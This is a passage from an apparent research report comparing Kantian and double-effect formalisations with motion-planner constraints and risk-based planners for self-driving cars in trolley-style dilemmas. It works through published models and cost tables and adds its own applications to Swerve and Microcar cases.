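Reading 1 permits pulling the lever. Person 6 dies because of the pull, but if the program forces survive6 to be true, the other five still survive, so his death does not cause any of the goals. Reading 2 counts him as used as a means because the pull causes his death. None of the goals benefits him, so Reading 2 forbids the pull. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone as a means, while Reading 2 may be closer to what some people expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

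Neither reading requires anyone to help others. In another of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob could rescue Alice from drowning but does nothing. He isn't using her, so both rescuing and refraining are permissible. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals positively affect the most people. Bob then has to rescue Alice. They base this on Kant's remark that people should further the ends of others as far as they can. The principle is a maximising rule with lower lexical priority than the ban on using people. It is stricter than an imperfect duty because it leaves no latitude.

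### Flowers and talents

Some of the model's verdicts are odd. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers, and his only goal is to make Celia happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, so Bob treats Alice as a means. Her happiness is not one of his goals, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the gift is impermissible although everyone benefits. The gift becomes permissible if the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that this requirement is demanding. By their definition, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among the goals of the trip. Most interpreters would say that the driver's agreement is enough, but the model does not represent consent.

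Lindner and Bentzen also describe a case their model cannot handle. Bob has the talent to become a great artist and wonders whether it is permissible to be lazy instead. Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents. In the model, however, Bob uses nobody by being lazy, and he benefits from either enjoying life or making art, so even the meritorious principle gives him no reason to prefer art. Adding other people who would enjoy his paintings would produce the right answer for the wrong reason, because Kant regarded developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

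The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient, which is a more serious limit for traffic. If two cars hit a pedestrian at the same moment and either impact would have killed her, neither impact is a but-for cause of her death. Under Reading 2, neither car's action would treat her as a means through her death. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge the general problem and point to more sophisticated definitions of causation.

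### The Swerve case in two versions

The only action in the published trolley model is pulling the lever, so the model cannot be used to test leaving the lever alone. The Swerve case needs both acting and refraining as options. The derivations below for the Swerve and Microcar cases are this report's own applications of the published definitions, and Lindner and Bentzen did not report them.

Let the actions be *keep* and *swerve*, and let the equations be

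hit1, …, hit5 := keep

hit6 := swerve

The goal of each action is to spare whoever is on the other path. Being hit affects a person negatively, and not being hit affects them positively.

Under Reading 1, swerving causes person 6 to be hit. But the other five would still be unharmed if hit6 were forced to be false, so hitting person 6 does not cause a goal. Similarly, if the car stays in its lane, hitting the five does not cause person 6 to be spared. Reading 1 therefore permits both actions. The meritorious principle then selects swerving, because the goals of swerving benefit five people and the goals of staying in the lane benefit only one.

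Reading 2 forbids both swerving and keeping the lane. Swerving harms person 6, who benefits from none of its goals, and keeping the lane does the same to each of the five. Since the car must do one or the other, engineers who chose Reading 2 would also need a logic for conflicting obligations.

Now suppose the modeller writes the first equation differently:

hit1, …, hit5 := not swerve

Each action still hits the same people as before, but Reading 2 now forbids only swerving. To test whether keeping the lane causes the five collisions, the program forces *keep* to be false and leaves everything else unchanged. *Swerve* is still false, so the five are still hit, and keeping the lane does not count as a cause.

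The two versions agree in every situation the model allows, since the car must take exactly one of the actions. They differ only about a car that neither keeps its lane nor swerves. Such a car hits nobody in the first version but hits the five in the second. A real car must do one or the other, but the but-for test uses the case where it does neither.

Lindner and Bentzen use the second form for the drowning case, where Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her. That is reasonable because Bob had no part in the accident. In the Swerve case, the car itself is the danger. If staying in the lane is a way of doing harm, as Woollard's analysis implies, the first form describes the case better. A modeller who chooses the second form in effect assumes that staying in the lane is an omission, and the program will then classify only swerving as wrong.

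One remedy would be to test each action by replacing it with the other instead of removing it. Replacing *keep* with *swerve* prevents the five collisions in both versions, so keeping the lane would count as their cause however the modeller wrote the equation. Reading 2 would then always forbid both actions, which removes an arbitrary feature of the model but leaves the car with no permissible option.

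### The Microcar case

The Microcar case needs a chain of events. Redirecting the small car causes a crash, the crash blocks the runaway car, and the five pedestrians are hit unless something blocks it:

crash := redirect

blocked := crash

hit1, …, hit5 := not blocked

Let the other action be *continue*, which leaves the small car alone. The goal of redirecting is to spare the five, and the goal of continuing is to spare the passenger. The crash affects the passenger negatively.

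Redirecting causes the crash, and without the crash the five would be hit. The crash therefore causes the goals and also affects the passenger, so he is a means under Reading 1. None of the goals benefits him, so Reading 1 forbids redirecting. Paulo and Kirchmair reach the same verdict.

The result depends on recording the harm to the passenger as part of the crash. A modeller could add a separate variable for his death,

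die := crash

and state that *die*, not *crash*, affects him. Forcing *die* to be false would then leave the crash in place and the five unharmed. The passenger would no longer be a means, so Reading 1 would permit redirecting, and the meritorious principle would require it. The table gives the verdicts for all four models.

| Model | Reading 1, then the meritorious principle | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
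| Swerve, with "hit1 to hit5 := keep" | Swerve | Both actions forbidden |
| Swerve, with "hit1 to hit5 := not swerve" | Swerve | Keep the lane |
| Microcar, where the crash affects the passenger | Do not redirect | Do not redirect |
| Microcar, where only his death affects him | Redirect | Do not redirect |

Treating the death as a separate variable has some justification, since an empty car would have stopped the runaway just as well. But the same step would excuse the agent in Footbridge, because the man's body stops the trolley and his death could be a separate variable that contributes nothing. To avoid this, the modeller has to say that being pushed in front of a trolley already affects him negatively. Foot's problem of how close a harm must be to the plan then becomes a question about which variables to include.

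### Double effect as a program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a different test for means. Under their version of the doctrine, an act with good and bad effects is allowed if it meets five conditions:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a set amount.
3. The agent intends only good effects.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
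5. The agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all.

The program checks the first four. The fifth, left for later work, would require reasoning about what the agent would want in other circumstances.

To check the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If it can no longer derive the good effect, the bad effect was a means to it. This check is close to Thomson's causal test for using someone.

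Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated a trolley heading for two people. In one scenario a switch sent the trolley towards a third person, and in the other the agent pushed him in front of it. The program allowed the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the fourth condition. For the switch, simulating the action took about 1.1 seconds and checking the fourth condition took about half a second, in a model of just 39 formulas. That is slow for driving, since a motion planner completes several cycles in that time.

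Deleting the person avoids the problem with Footbridge, because the man's body disappears along with his death. In the Microcar case, the result depends on how the modeller describes the bad effect. If it is "the passenger is dead", deleting the passenger leaves the small car in place, so the fourth condition allows the collision. If it is "the small car is crushed with the passenger inside", the program deletes the car too, the runaway hits the five, and the fourth condition forbids the collision. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes less intuitive when the cause and the effect involve the same object. In their example, a bat breaks a window, and the program deletes the window along with the bat.

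The two approaches also disagree about cases outside traffic. Double effect permits Bob's gift of flowers, since nothing bad happens to anyone. But it forbids having a leg amputated to survive, because it rules out harm as a means even when the person harmed benefits. Lindner and Bentzen allow the amputation because the patient is also the end of the action.

Applying the doctrine requires knowing what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An inspector who saw only the cars' movements could not tell them apart. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify that a system complies if its internal workings are hidden, and that asking it to state its intentions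 would mean relying on its honesty. In their simulation, they supplied the intention indirectly by giving the agent an obligation to save the two people on the track.

### How much the modeller decides

In both formalisms, the modeller supplies the goals. A planner that minimises expected harm has a cost function, and engineers would have to decide which effects of its actions count as goals. Lindner and Bentzen's definition of an end also makes the list of goals easy to abuse. They informally describe goals as consequences of the action, but their formal definition does not require a goal to come about. A modeller could list "person 6 is not hit" as a goal of swerving. The action would then count as treating person 6 as an end, and Reading 2 would permit the car to run him over.

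The models are still useful. Two engineers who disagree about the Microcar case can compare their models line by line and find that the difference is whether the crash itself or only the death affects the passenger. Lindner and Bentzen hope their theory will help people discuss such differences, and they have implemented it in HERA, a free software library written in Python. They also hope that robots, including self-driving cars, will eventually make such judgements automatically. A car would then have to build the model itself, including the equations and the goals. HERA starts from a model that somebody has already written, and it can check only whether a verdict follows from that model, not whether the model describes the crash correctly.

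### Universal law from Powers to Singh

The Formula of Universal Law seems easier to automate, because applying it only requires checking whether a maxim leads to a contradiction. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006), Powers considers three ways to automate it. The simplest is to deduce from a maxim and the facts whether an act is forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, he warns that such a test may be vacuous, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims.

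Powers's second approach adds commonsense reasoning with rules that have exceptions, so the machine can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. His third treats ethical deliberation like belief revision, so each new maxim must fit those the machine already holds. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), it is unclear how the machine would make that update. Lindner and Bentzen write that Powers gave neither a detailed formalisation nor a program.

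Later work depends on a particular interpretation of "contradiction". On the logical reading, a maxim of making false promises fails because nobody could act on it if everybody did. Killing is harder to rule out this way, because it doesn't depend on a social practice and remains possible however many people do it. In a 1985 article on the formula, Korsgaard defended a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. If you willed such a law, she writes, you would "in effect will the thwarting of your own purpose".

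Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented this reading in Isabelle, a program that searches for and checks mathematical proofs. Her maxims consist of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. Willing a maxim means doing A whenever C holds. A maxim is effective if G comes about when the agent wills the maxim, and not otherwise. A maxim is prohibited if it stops being effective when everybody wills it.

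Singh added this rule to an existing logic of obligation in about 100 lines of code. Isabelle's tools showed that the rule did not already follow from that logic and that adding it did not make the logic inconsistent. Unexpectedly, the rule becomes inconsistent unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast".

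Singh's main demonstration explains why lying is wrong but joking is not, although both involve saying something false. A lie achieves its purpose only if somebody believes it, and she assumes that nobody believes a statement once everybody utters it falsely. Universal lying therefore defeats the liar's purpose. A joke can amuse people who do not believe it, so the assumption creates no problem for joking.

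The system also permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, a well-known difficulty for Kant. Singh follows Korsgaard's argument that the murderer conceals his intentions, so the maxim is about lying to a liar. But according to a comment in the proof, the commonsense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof does not use them. The permission therefore gives little support to Korsgaard's argument.

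Singh checked her system against eight properties that a Kantian logic should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. It passed all eight tests, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two and the base logic passed none. Because Singh chose the tests and refined her system against them, its score does not show that it would judge new cases well. She opens the paper with a car that must either kill three pedestrians or hit a tree and kill its passenger, but the dilemmas she runs through Isabelle are about lying. To apply the system to the car, somebody would first have to translate the situation into a maxim, which she leaves to future work.

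### Olson's logic and the false promise

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also uses the practical reading, but represents causes and the agent's will more explicitly. In his example, Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan. Her maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The first part of a maxim is the act and the second is its purpose. Two of Olson's rules are central. Anyone who acts on a maxim takes the act to be a cause of the purpose, and anyone who wills something also wills everything it entails.

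The next step turns the maxim into a universal law. It would make no sense to imagine everybody making false promises to Jan, so the logic replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", while anyone named only in the act becomes "someone". Karli's maxim becomes

∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

This means that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. The proof also needs three background facts:

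- Somebody other than Karli wants money to travel.
- Promising to repay brings in money only if the other person believes the promise.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If Karli wills the universal law, the first fact implies that somebody makes a false promise. The third fact then implies that nobody believes promises, and the second that Karli's promise will not get her the money. But when she wills her maxim, she takes the promise to be a way of getting the money. She therefore wills both that the promise works and that it does not, so acting on her maxim is impermissible.

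The third fact is too strong. Taken literally, it means that a single false promise anywhere destroys everybody's trust, so Karli's own promise already prevents her from getting the money. The contradiction therefore follows from her maxim and the second and third facts, without the universal law. Olson partly recognises the difficulty, noting that promising survives occasional breaches and that his logic would need ways of expressing "most" and "few" to represent this.

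His second example uses universalisation properly. Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone did this, somebody who wanted the same job would murder her, and the plan would fail. The practical reading can therefore condemn killing without assuming that killing is wrong, but the argument depends on the word "securely" and on Karli having a competitor.

Olson also distinguishes two kinds of contradiction. In the first two examples, the act would no longer serve its purpose, and this contradiction creates a perfect duty. In a third example, Karli never helps anyone, to have more leisure. If everybody did the same, she would not get the help that every human being needs to stay alive, and she must be alive to will anything. This contradiction creates an imperfect duty to help some people at some time.

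In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows. A program that lacks a relevant fact will therefore tend to permit maxims it should reject. Without the fact that promises depend on trust, for example, it would permit Karli's maxim. Even a program with all the relevant facts cannot always determine whether a contradiction exists. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out about their own system, no algorithm can settle every question in first-order logic, on which these systems build. A program may find a contradiction quickly, but a long search that finds none does not prove that none exists.

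### How the wording of a maxim changes the verdict

Neither Singh nor Olson tests the maxim "I will swerve into a bystander to save my passenger", but Olson's method turns it into the law that everyone who wants their passenger saved swerves into someone. A car has no maxims, so the agent here is whoever decides how the car behaves. The law doesn't mention an impending crash because Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims, so that people can't keep adding circumstances until a maxim passes.

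Whether this law contradicts the maxim depends on the background facts and on small differences in wording. The third and fourth rows use the same purpose as the second. The fourth also requires maxims that include circumstances, as Singh's do.

| Wording | What happens when everyone adopts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I will swerve into a bystander to save my passenger in this crash" | The swerve still saves the passenger | Permissible |
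| "I will swerve into a bystander to keep my passenger safe" | The passenger is in danger from other cars whenever she walks anywhere | Impermissible |
| "I will steer left to keep my passenger safe" | No contradiction, if the program has no fact linking steering left with danger to pedestrians | Permissible |
| "When I control the car with this serial number, I will swerve into a bystander to keep my passenger safe" | Nobody else is ever in these circumstances, so no other car swerves | Permissible |

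The second verdict relies on the extra fact that a passenger is secure only if no other car swerves into people, as in Olson's murder case, where Karli wants to hold the job securely. The third wording leaves out the victim. Olson similarly warns that his own system might permit murder if somebody described it as destroying "a collection of cells". The fourth raises what philosophers call the tailoring objection. Singh illustrates it with a maxim of lying for money "when my name is John Doe", which passes her test although it should not.

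The wording of a maxim can also make harmless conduct fail the universal law test. Suppose a manufacturer's maxim is "I will program my cars to swerve into bystanders in order to outsell my competitors". If every manufacturer did this, none would gain an advantage, so the maxim is impermissible. The same reasoning condemns "I will fit better brakes in order to outsell my competitors". In both cases the contradiction comes from the lost advantage and is unrelated to any harm to bystanders.

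A second principle, respect for autonomy, might catch maxims that wrongly pass the universalisation test. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) describes a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to program machines with a version of Kantian ethics that combines the two. A rule about autonomy could protect the bystander even when the maxim can be a universal law. But applying it would require identifying whose autonomy a manoeuvre violates, and in the Swerve case both options override somebody's will to live.

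A Kantian can reply that nobody is free to choose the maxim's wording. In Millgram's account of the test, the first step is to identify the maxim, which states how the agent understands the action and why they propose it. A serial number belongs in the maxim only if it matters to the agent. Investigators could look for a manufacturer's real maxim in its specifications, test reports and internal messages. If engineers had discussed hitting pedestrians to protect customers, the company could not defend itself by describing the manoeuvre as steering left. The reply is less helpful when members of a design team approved the same software for different reasons.

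It also gives a computer no way to find the right description. Singh suggests that future systems could use rules of thumb for judging which circumstances are morally relevant, or learn maxims from data. Sanwoolu argues that people can apply the universal-law test to an AI system even if it is not a moral agent, and would use Kant's principle to guide how maxims are created as well as to test them. Olson accepts that choosing a description probably still requires moral judgement. His logic contains no rule against killing bystanders, but it can be used to show that the swerve is wrong only if somebody has already recognised that the description should include hitting the bystander.

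## Putting constraints into a vehicle's motion planner

Engineers can also build a moral rule into a motion planner without writing it in logic. They usually state the planner's task as an optimisation problem, in which each candidate path x has costs c₁(x) to cₙ(x), such as delay and collision risk, with weights w₁ to wₙ:

minimise w₁c₁(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x)

subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0

Each condition on g is a hard constraint. If g₁(x) is the distance in metres by which the car crosses the kerb, then g₁(x) ≤ 0 means the car stays off the pavement.

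### Outcomes as costs and duties as constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare minimising a cost to consequentialism, because the planner picks the path with the best predicted result. They liken a constraint on the path to a deontological rule, since no gain elsewhere can justify breaking it. Engineers could try to get the same effect as a constraint by making the cost of a collision a million times that of a sharp turn of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this, partly because costs of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme steering or braking.

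Gerdes and Thornton also doubt that engineers could write a good cost function for harm. It would need far more information than a car's sensors provide, and it could produce perverse results. A car that gave most weight to its own occupants might hit a pedestrian rather than another car, because that collision would harm the occupants less. They therefore replace harm with collisions, which are easier to detect, and rank them in the style of Asimov's laws. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless this is the only way to obey the first rule, and it should not hit any other object unless this is the only way to obey the first two.

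These rules require the car to avoid its own collisions, not to prevent harm in general. When Keeling's motorcyclist skids towards a crowd, the rules give a nearby self-driving car no reason to drive into him to protect the crowd. They therefore reproduce part of the distinction between doing and allowing harm without using the concept.

Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat traffic law as a cost because human drivers routinely weigh it against other aims, as when they cross a double yellow line to pass a parked van. They simulated a car whose lane was blocked by an obstacle. With both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there. With softer boundaries, it passed on the left or used the shoulder, depending on the weights. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with a real vehicle on a similarly obstructed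 road.

*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford's AI institute, argues that a car should break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists about a test case in which a car overtakes a slow cyclist across a double yellow line. The specialists put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules.

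Constraints in a motion planner resemble deontological rules only in form. *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Brown, Funke and colleagues, 2016) describes a controller that follows a desired path as closely as it can within two limits, one for the car's stability and one for obstacles. The optimiser handles both limits in the same way, although a car that exceeds the stability limit and skids does not thereby break a moral duty. Gerdes and Thornton's rules do not mention consent, maxims or using people, so a car that obeys them is deontological only in the broad sense adopted in Poszler's review.

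### The price of a breach

In an unavoidable accident, no path satisfies a rule against hitting anyone. The optimiser would then return no answer, and the car still has to do something. Engineers usually deal with this by adding a slack variable, ε, which measures how far a path breaks a condition. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) gives the standard form. If f(x) is the original cost and u is the price of one unit of slack, the problem becomes

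minimise f(x) + uε

subject to g(x) ≤ ε and ε ≥ 0

*Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the penalty for breaking a rule must be high enough to stop the planner from breaking it when it could keep it. If a hard stop added 4 to the cost and driving over the pavement added only 3, the planner would choose the pavement to spare its passengers discomfort. With a high enough penalty, the rule works like a hard constraint whenever some path satisfies it. When no path does, the rule becomes a cost, and Gerdes and Thornton accept that the planner's reasoning is then consequentialist.

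Suppose a planner has one softened constraint against hitting people in the car's lane and another against hitting people on the pavement. The penalty is 10 for each person hit in the lane and 35 for each person hit on the pavement, because the designers wanted to give bystanders extra protection. One person is on the pavement, and the car cannot stop on the ice.

| People in the lane | Cost of staying in the lane | Cost of mounting the pavement | Path chosen |
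|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35 | Stay in the lane |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | Stay in the lane |
| 4 | 40 | 35 | Mount the pavement |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | Mount the pavement |

The planner breaches the constraint when there are four people in the lane and one on the pavement, or eight in the lane and two on the pavement. In effect, the designers have adopted threshold deontology, except that their threshold is a ratio of 3.5 to 1 instead of a fixed difference in numbers. Raising the penalty for hitting a bystander to 1,000 moves the threshold to 101 people in the lane for each bystander, but with any finite penalty, the planner will still breach the constraint if enough people are in the lane.

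In this example, the designers could have kept the pavement rule as a hard constraint, because the car could obey it by staying in the lane. The conflict arose only because they had also written a rule against hitting people in the lane. If they had treated those collisions as costs instead, the planner would have stayed in the lane every time. A rule like Hübner and White's, which protects uninvolved people, can therefore remain a hard constraint in most unavoidable accidents.

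A planner cannot always satisfy its constraints. A real vehicle can leave the region they allow, for example when another car shunts it towards the pavement, and the planner then needs some fallback. One option is to let a path break a soft constraint only by a set amount, as the planner in *Representing the Unknown* (2018) does. This works for distances, such as crossing a kerb by 20 centimetres, but not for a rule against hitting somebody, which a car cannot break by degrees.

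Engineers can also settle moral questions unintentionally through details of the code. To save computing time, the controller in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* shares one slack variable among several constraints, so only the largest violation at each moment is penalized. This is harmless for limits on road position and steering. But if engineers used the same shortcut for collisions, with a separate constraint for each person, the penalty for hitting five people could be no higher than for hitting one.

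An inspector can infer a car's ethical weights from its behaviour even when nobody wrote them down. *Ethics2vec* (2025) treats any control law, hand-written or not, as if it minimised a weighted sum of ethical criteria, and works out which weights would explain its actions. In the example above, an inspector who saw the car stay in its lane for three people and leave it for four could infer that it weights a bystander between three and four times as heavily as a person in the lane. But if the car stayed in its lane in every test, with up to 50 people there, the inspector would know only that the ratio was at least 50, and could not tell from behaviour alone whether the car had a hard constraint or a very large weight.

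### Ranked rules

Gerdes and Thornton enforce their ranking by giving more important rules larger penalties, so enough breaches of a lower rule could still outweigh a breach of a higher one. A planner with true lexical priority works in stages instead. It first finds the smallest possible breach of the top rule and discards every path that does worse. Among the remaining paths, it minimises breaches of the next rule, and so on down the list. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, mention a planner of this type that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risk in that order.

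The ranking has to cover every conflict the car may meet. Suppose the engineers have not ranked "do not endanger the passenger" against "do not drive onto an occupied pavement". If an oncoming lorry forces the car to break one of these rules, the ranking does not determine which one, and the outcome may depend on which rule happens to come first in the code.

A complete ranking of rules can still leave the Swerve case undecided. If all six people are pedestrians, both paths break Gerdes and Thornton's first rule. A planner that counts the people hit will swerve, but one that records only whether the rule is broken will treat the paths as tied and move down the ranking to traffic law, which probably favours staying in the lane. Both planners use the same ranking, so whether the number of people matters depends on how engineers measure a breach.

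The table compares how five designs behave when the car cannot stop. In the last column, the car is already sliding onto the pavement and can steer only toward one person or toward two.

| Design | Three in the lane, one on the pavement | Five in the lane, one on the pavement | Sliding towards one or two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pavement rule, lane collisions as costs | Stay in the lane | Stay in the lane | No solution |
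| Two softened rules priced at 10 and 35 | Stay in the lane | Mount the pavement | Hit one |
| Pavement rule ranked above lane rule | Stay in the lane | Stay in the lane | Hit one |
| One rule against hitting people, counted by number | Mount the pavement | Mount the pavement | Hit one |
| One rule against hitting people, either kept or broken, then traffic law | Stay in the lane | Stay in the lane | No preference |

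Ranking the pavement rule above the lane rule looks best for someone who accepts Hübner and White's rule, because it protects the bystander however many people are in the lane and still determines what the car should do when it is sliding. The ranking is harder to defend when the harm is only probable, since even a tiny risk to someone on the pavement would outweigh near-certain death in the lane.

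### Planners that distribute risk

More recent planners score each path by the risk it imposes, combining the probability of a collision with the severity of the injuries. Li and Okhrin describe one that weighs five aims: reducing total risk, protecting whoever is worst off, treating people equally, accounting for responsibility and limiting the risk to any one person. The weights can follow regional guidelines. Unlike harm minimisation, such a planner accounts for who bears the risk as well as how much there is. But in the Swerve case, somebody faces near-certain death on either path, so neither limiting individual risk nor protecting the worst off favours one lane. Reducing total risk favours the swerve, and responsibility could count against it if the five had run into the road.

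Li and Okhrin's own system, EthicAR, learns to drive by trial and error on recordings of real traffic. It has one score for ordinary driving goals, J(π), and another for the ethical risk that its driving policy π imposes on all road users, D(π). Training aims for the best driving score that keeps the risk within a budget, η:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty for risk. It rises automatically while the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy is safely within it. Because dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, training samples them more often than they occur. A separate module turns the chosen speed and lane position into a smooth path.

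Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while still driving well. The test setup probably helped, because the system estimated collision risks with pedestrians and cyclists from the routes they actually went on to take, with some random error added, whereas a car on the road has to predict those routes.

The budget also differs from a constraint in the deontologist's sense because it limits a policy's expected total risk, with later risks counting for less, rather than what the car may do to anyone in a particular crash. A car could stay within the budget by driving very gently almost all the time and still steer into a bystander in a rare emergency.

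### What a constraint costs in a simulated rescue

Researchers can measure how much a constraint reduces an agent's performance by running the same agent with and without it. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) did this with a simulated rescue vehicle. Their experiment combines rules and costs in much the same way as a motion planner, although it does not involve driving in traffic.

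The vehicle moved around a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, each of whom had to be reached within 45 units of time. A user assigned it one victim to save. Some cells were hazardous, and a rule told the vehicle not to enter them. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five agents on 1,000 random grids:

- The amoral agent went straight to the assigned victim and ignored the rule.
- The utilitarian agent also stopped for other victims whenever this raised its score, in which a rescue was worth 100 points and exposure to hazards counted only as a small cost.
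- The deontic agent went to the assigned victim but obeyed the rule.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent obeyed the rule and stopped for others.
- The dutiful agent did the same, but made at most one extra stop, and only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

When entering a hazardous cell took no extra time, the amoral agent saved the assigned victim in every run, while obeying the rule reduced the deontic agent's rate to 81.1 per cent. When each hazardous cell took five extra units of time, the deontic agent did better, saving the assigned victim in 81.3 per cent of runs against the amoral agent's 72.6 per cent. The amoral agent took no account of the delays, so this result doesn't show that constraints improve results in general. An agent that planned for the delays might have avoided most of the hazards without any rule.

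Adding a duty to the assigned victim made a larger difference. Without the time penalty, the utilitarian-deontic agent saved the assigned victim in 50.7 per cent of runs, compared with 81.1 per cent for the dutiful agent. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, an average of 1.54 against 1.36. Stopping for whoever was nearby evidently helped less than the planner predicted, so a rule against abandoning the first victim corrected for short-sighted planning.

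Breaking the rule harmed nobody in this simulation, because the rule only kept the vehicle off dangerous ground. The results therefore provide little evidence about a ban on killing one person to save others, which is meant to hold even when more people die as a result.

### Checking whether a path uses someone

None of the planners described so far can apply the Formula of Humanity, because they score only what happens on each path. Suppose a car's brakes have failed and five people are crossing ahead. On path A, the car turns into a side street and kills a cyclist there. On path B, it carries on and kills a cyclist in front of it, and the impact slows it enough for the five to get clear. A planner that counts deaths rates the paths equally because each leads to one death, even though hitting the cyclist is the means of saving the five only on path B.

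To detect the difference, the planner would have to predict what would happen if the cyclist were not there. The following check is an illustration of how it might do this, based on Thomson's causal test. For each path x and each person p whom the car would hit:

1. Predict the harm to everyone except p. Call this H(x).
2. Remove p from the simulation, keep the same steering and braking commands, and predict the harm to the same people again. Call this H₋ₚ(x).
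3. Reject the path if H₋ₚ(x) − H(x) exceeds a small tolerance.

On path A, the five are safe with or without the cyclist, so the difference is 0. On path B, removing the cyclist leads to five deaths, so the difference is 5 and the planner rejects the path. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program deletes people from a set of logical statements for the same purpose, but the planner deletes them from a physical simulation, so nobody has to write the statements first.

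The simulation must keep the commands fixed, not the path. If the car moved through the same positions at the same speeds in both runs, removing the cyclist could never change anything. The simulation must also model how a collision slows the car. Many planners don't need to model this because they treat people only as areas to avoid. Such a planner might still take path B, but the cyclist's effect on the car could not influence that choice.

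That effect would be small in any case. If a car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary person of 75 kilograms and the two move on together, their speed is

50 × 1,500 / 1,575 ≈ 47.6 km/h

A stationary microcar of 500 kilograms would reduce the speed to 37.5 km/h. The check therefore matters most for collisions between vehicles, where engineers must decide whether to remove only the occupant or the whole vehicle. The verdict on the Microcar case depends on that choice, as it does with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program.

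Like Lindner and Bentzen's but-for test, the check fails when either of two causes would be enough, as when two cyclists are side by side and either could slow the car alone. Removing groups as well as individuals would fix this, but n people form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so the number of simulations grows quickly.

A planner could instead check whether it would still have chosen the path if the person had been absent. This is closer to Kleingeld's question about what an agent plans to do with someone. The cyclist's absence would make path A more attractive but would remove the reason for taking path B. Either version requires predicting a situation that will not occur, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues suggest causal and counterfactual models for later work on their agents.

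### Braking as the default

Hölzer would avoid most of these choices by having the car brake. He works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote his article as a doctoral student and says the views are his own. His main objection to swerving is uncertainty. He argues that a swerve is justified only if the car can reliably estimate the extra risk, but other road users, including some it has not detected, may react unpredictably. Leaving the road adds uneven surfaces, weaker control and a risk of rolling over. Current systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, so even the comparison between five people and one may be based on a miscount.

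He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a person remains ready to take over. As he summarises it, the car may evade an imminent collision only under three conditions:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

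In a planner, these conditions would be hard constraints on evasive paths, and braking would always remain available. In the Swerve case, the car would have to brake towards the five, because swerving would hit the one. This holds however many people are in the lane, although the first condition alone would often favour the swerve.

Hölzer argues for a rule much like Lawlor's but doesn't claim that swerving would wrong anybody. He recommends that the car brake without swerving until engineers can manage the uncertainties, so better sensors and predictions would weaken his case, but not an argument based on the claims of uninvolved people. He also thinks that real dilemmas would mostly result from somebody's unlawful behaviour, and that it is questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. This doesn't help when the car itself is at fault.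 If its brakes fail as it approaches five people on a crossing, it can't follow the braking rule, and the planner has to use whatever weights or rankings its designers gave it.

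## Absolute prohibitions when harm is only probable

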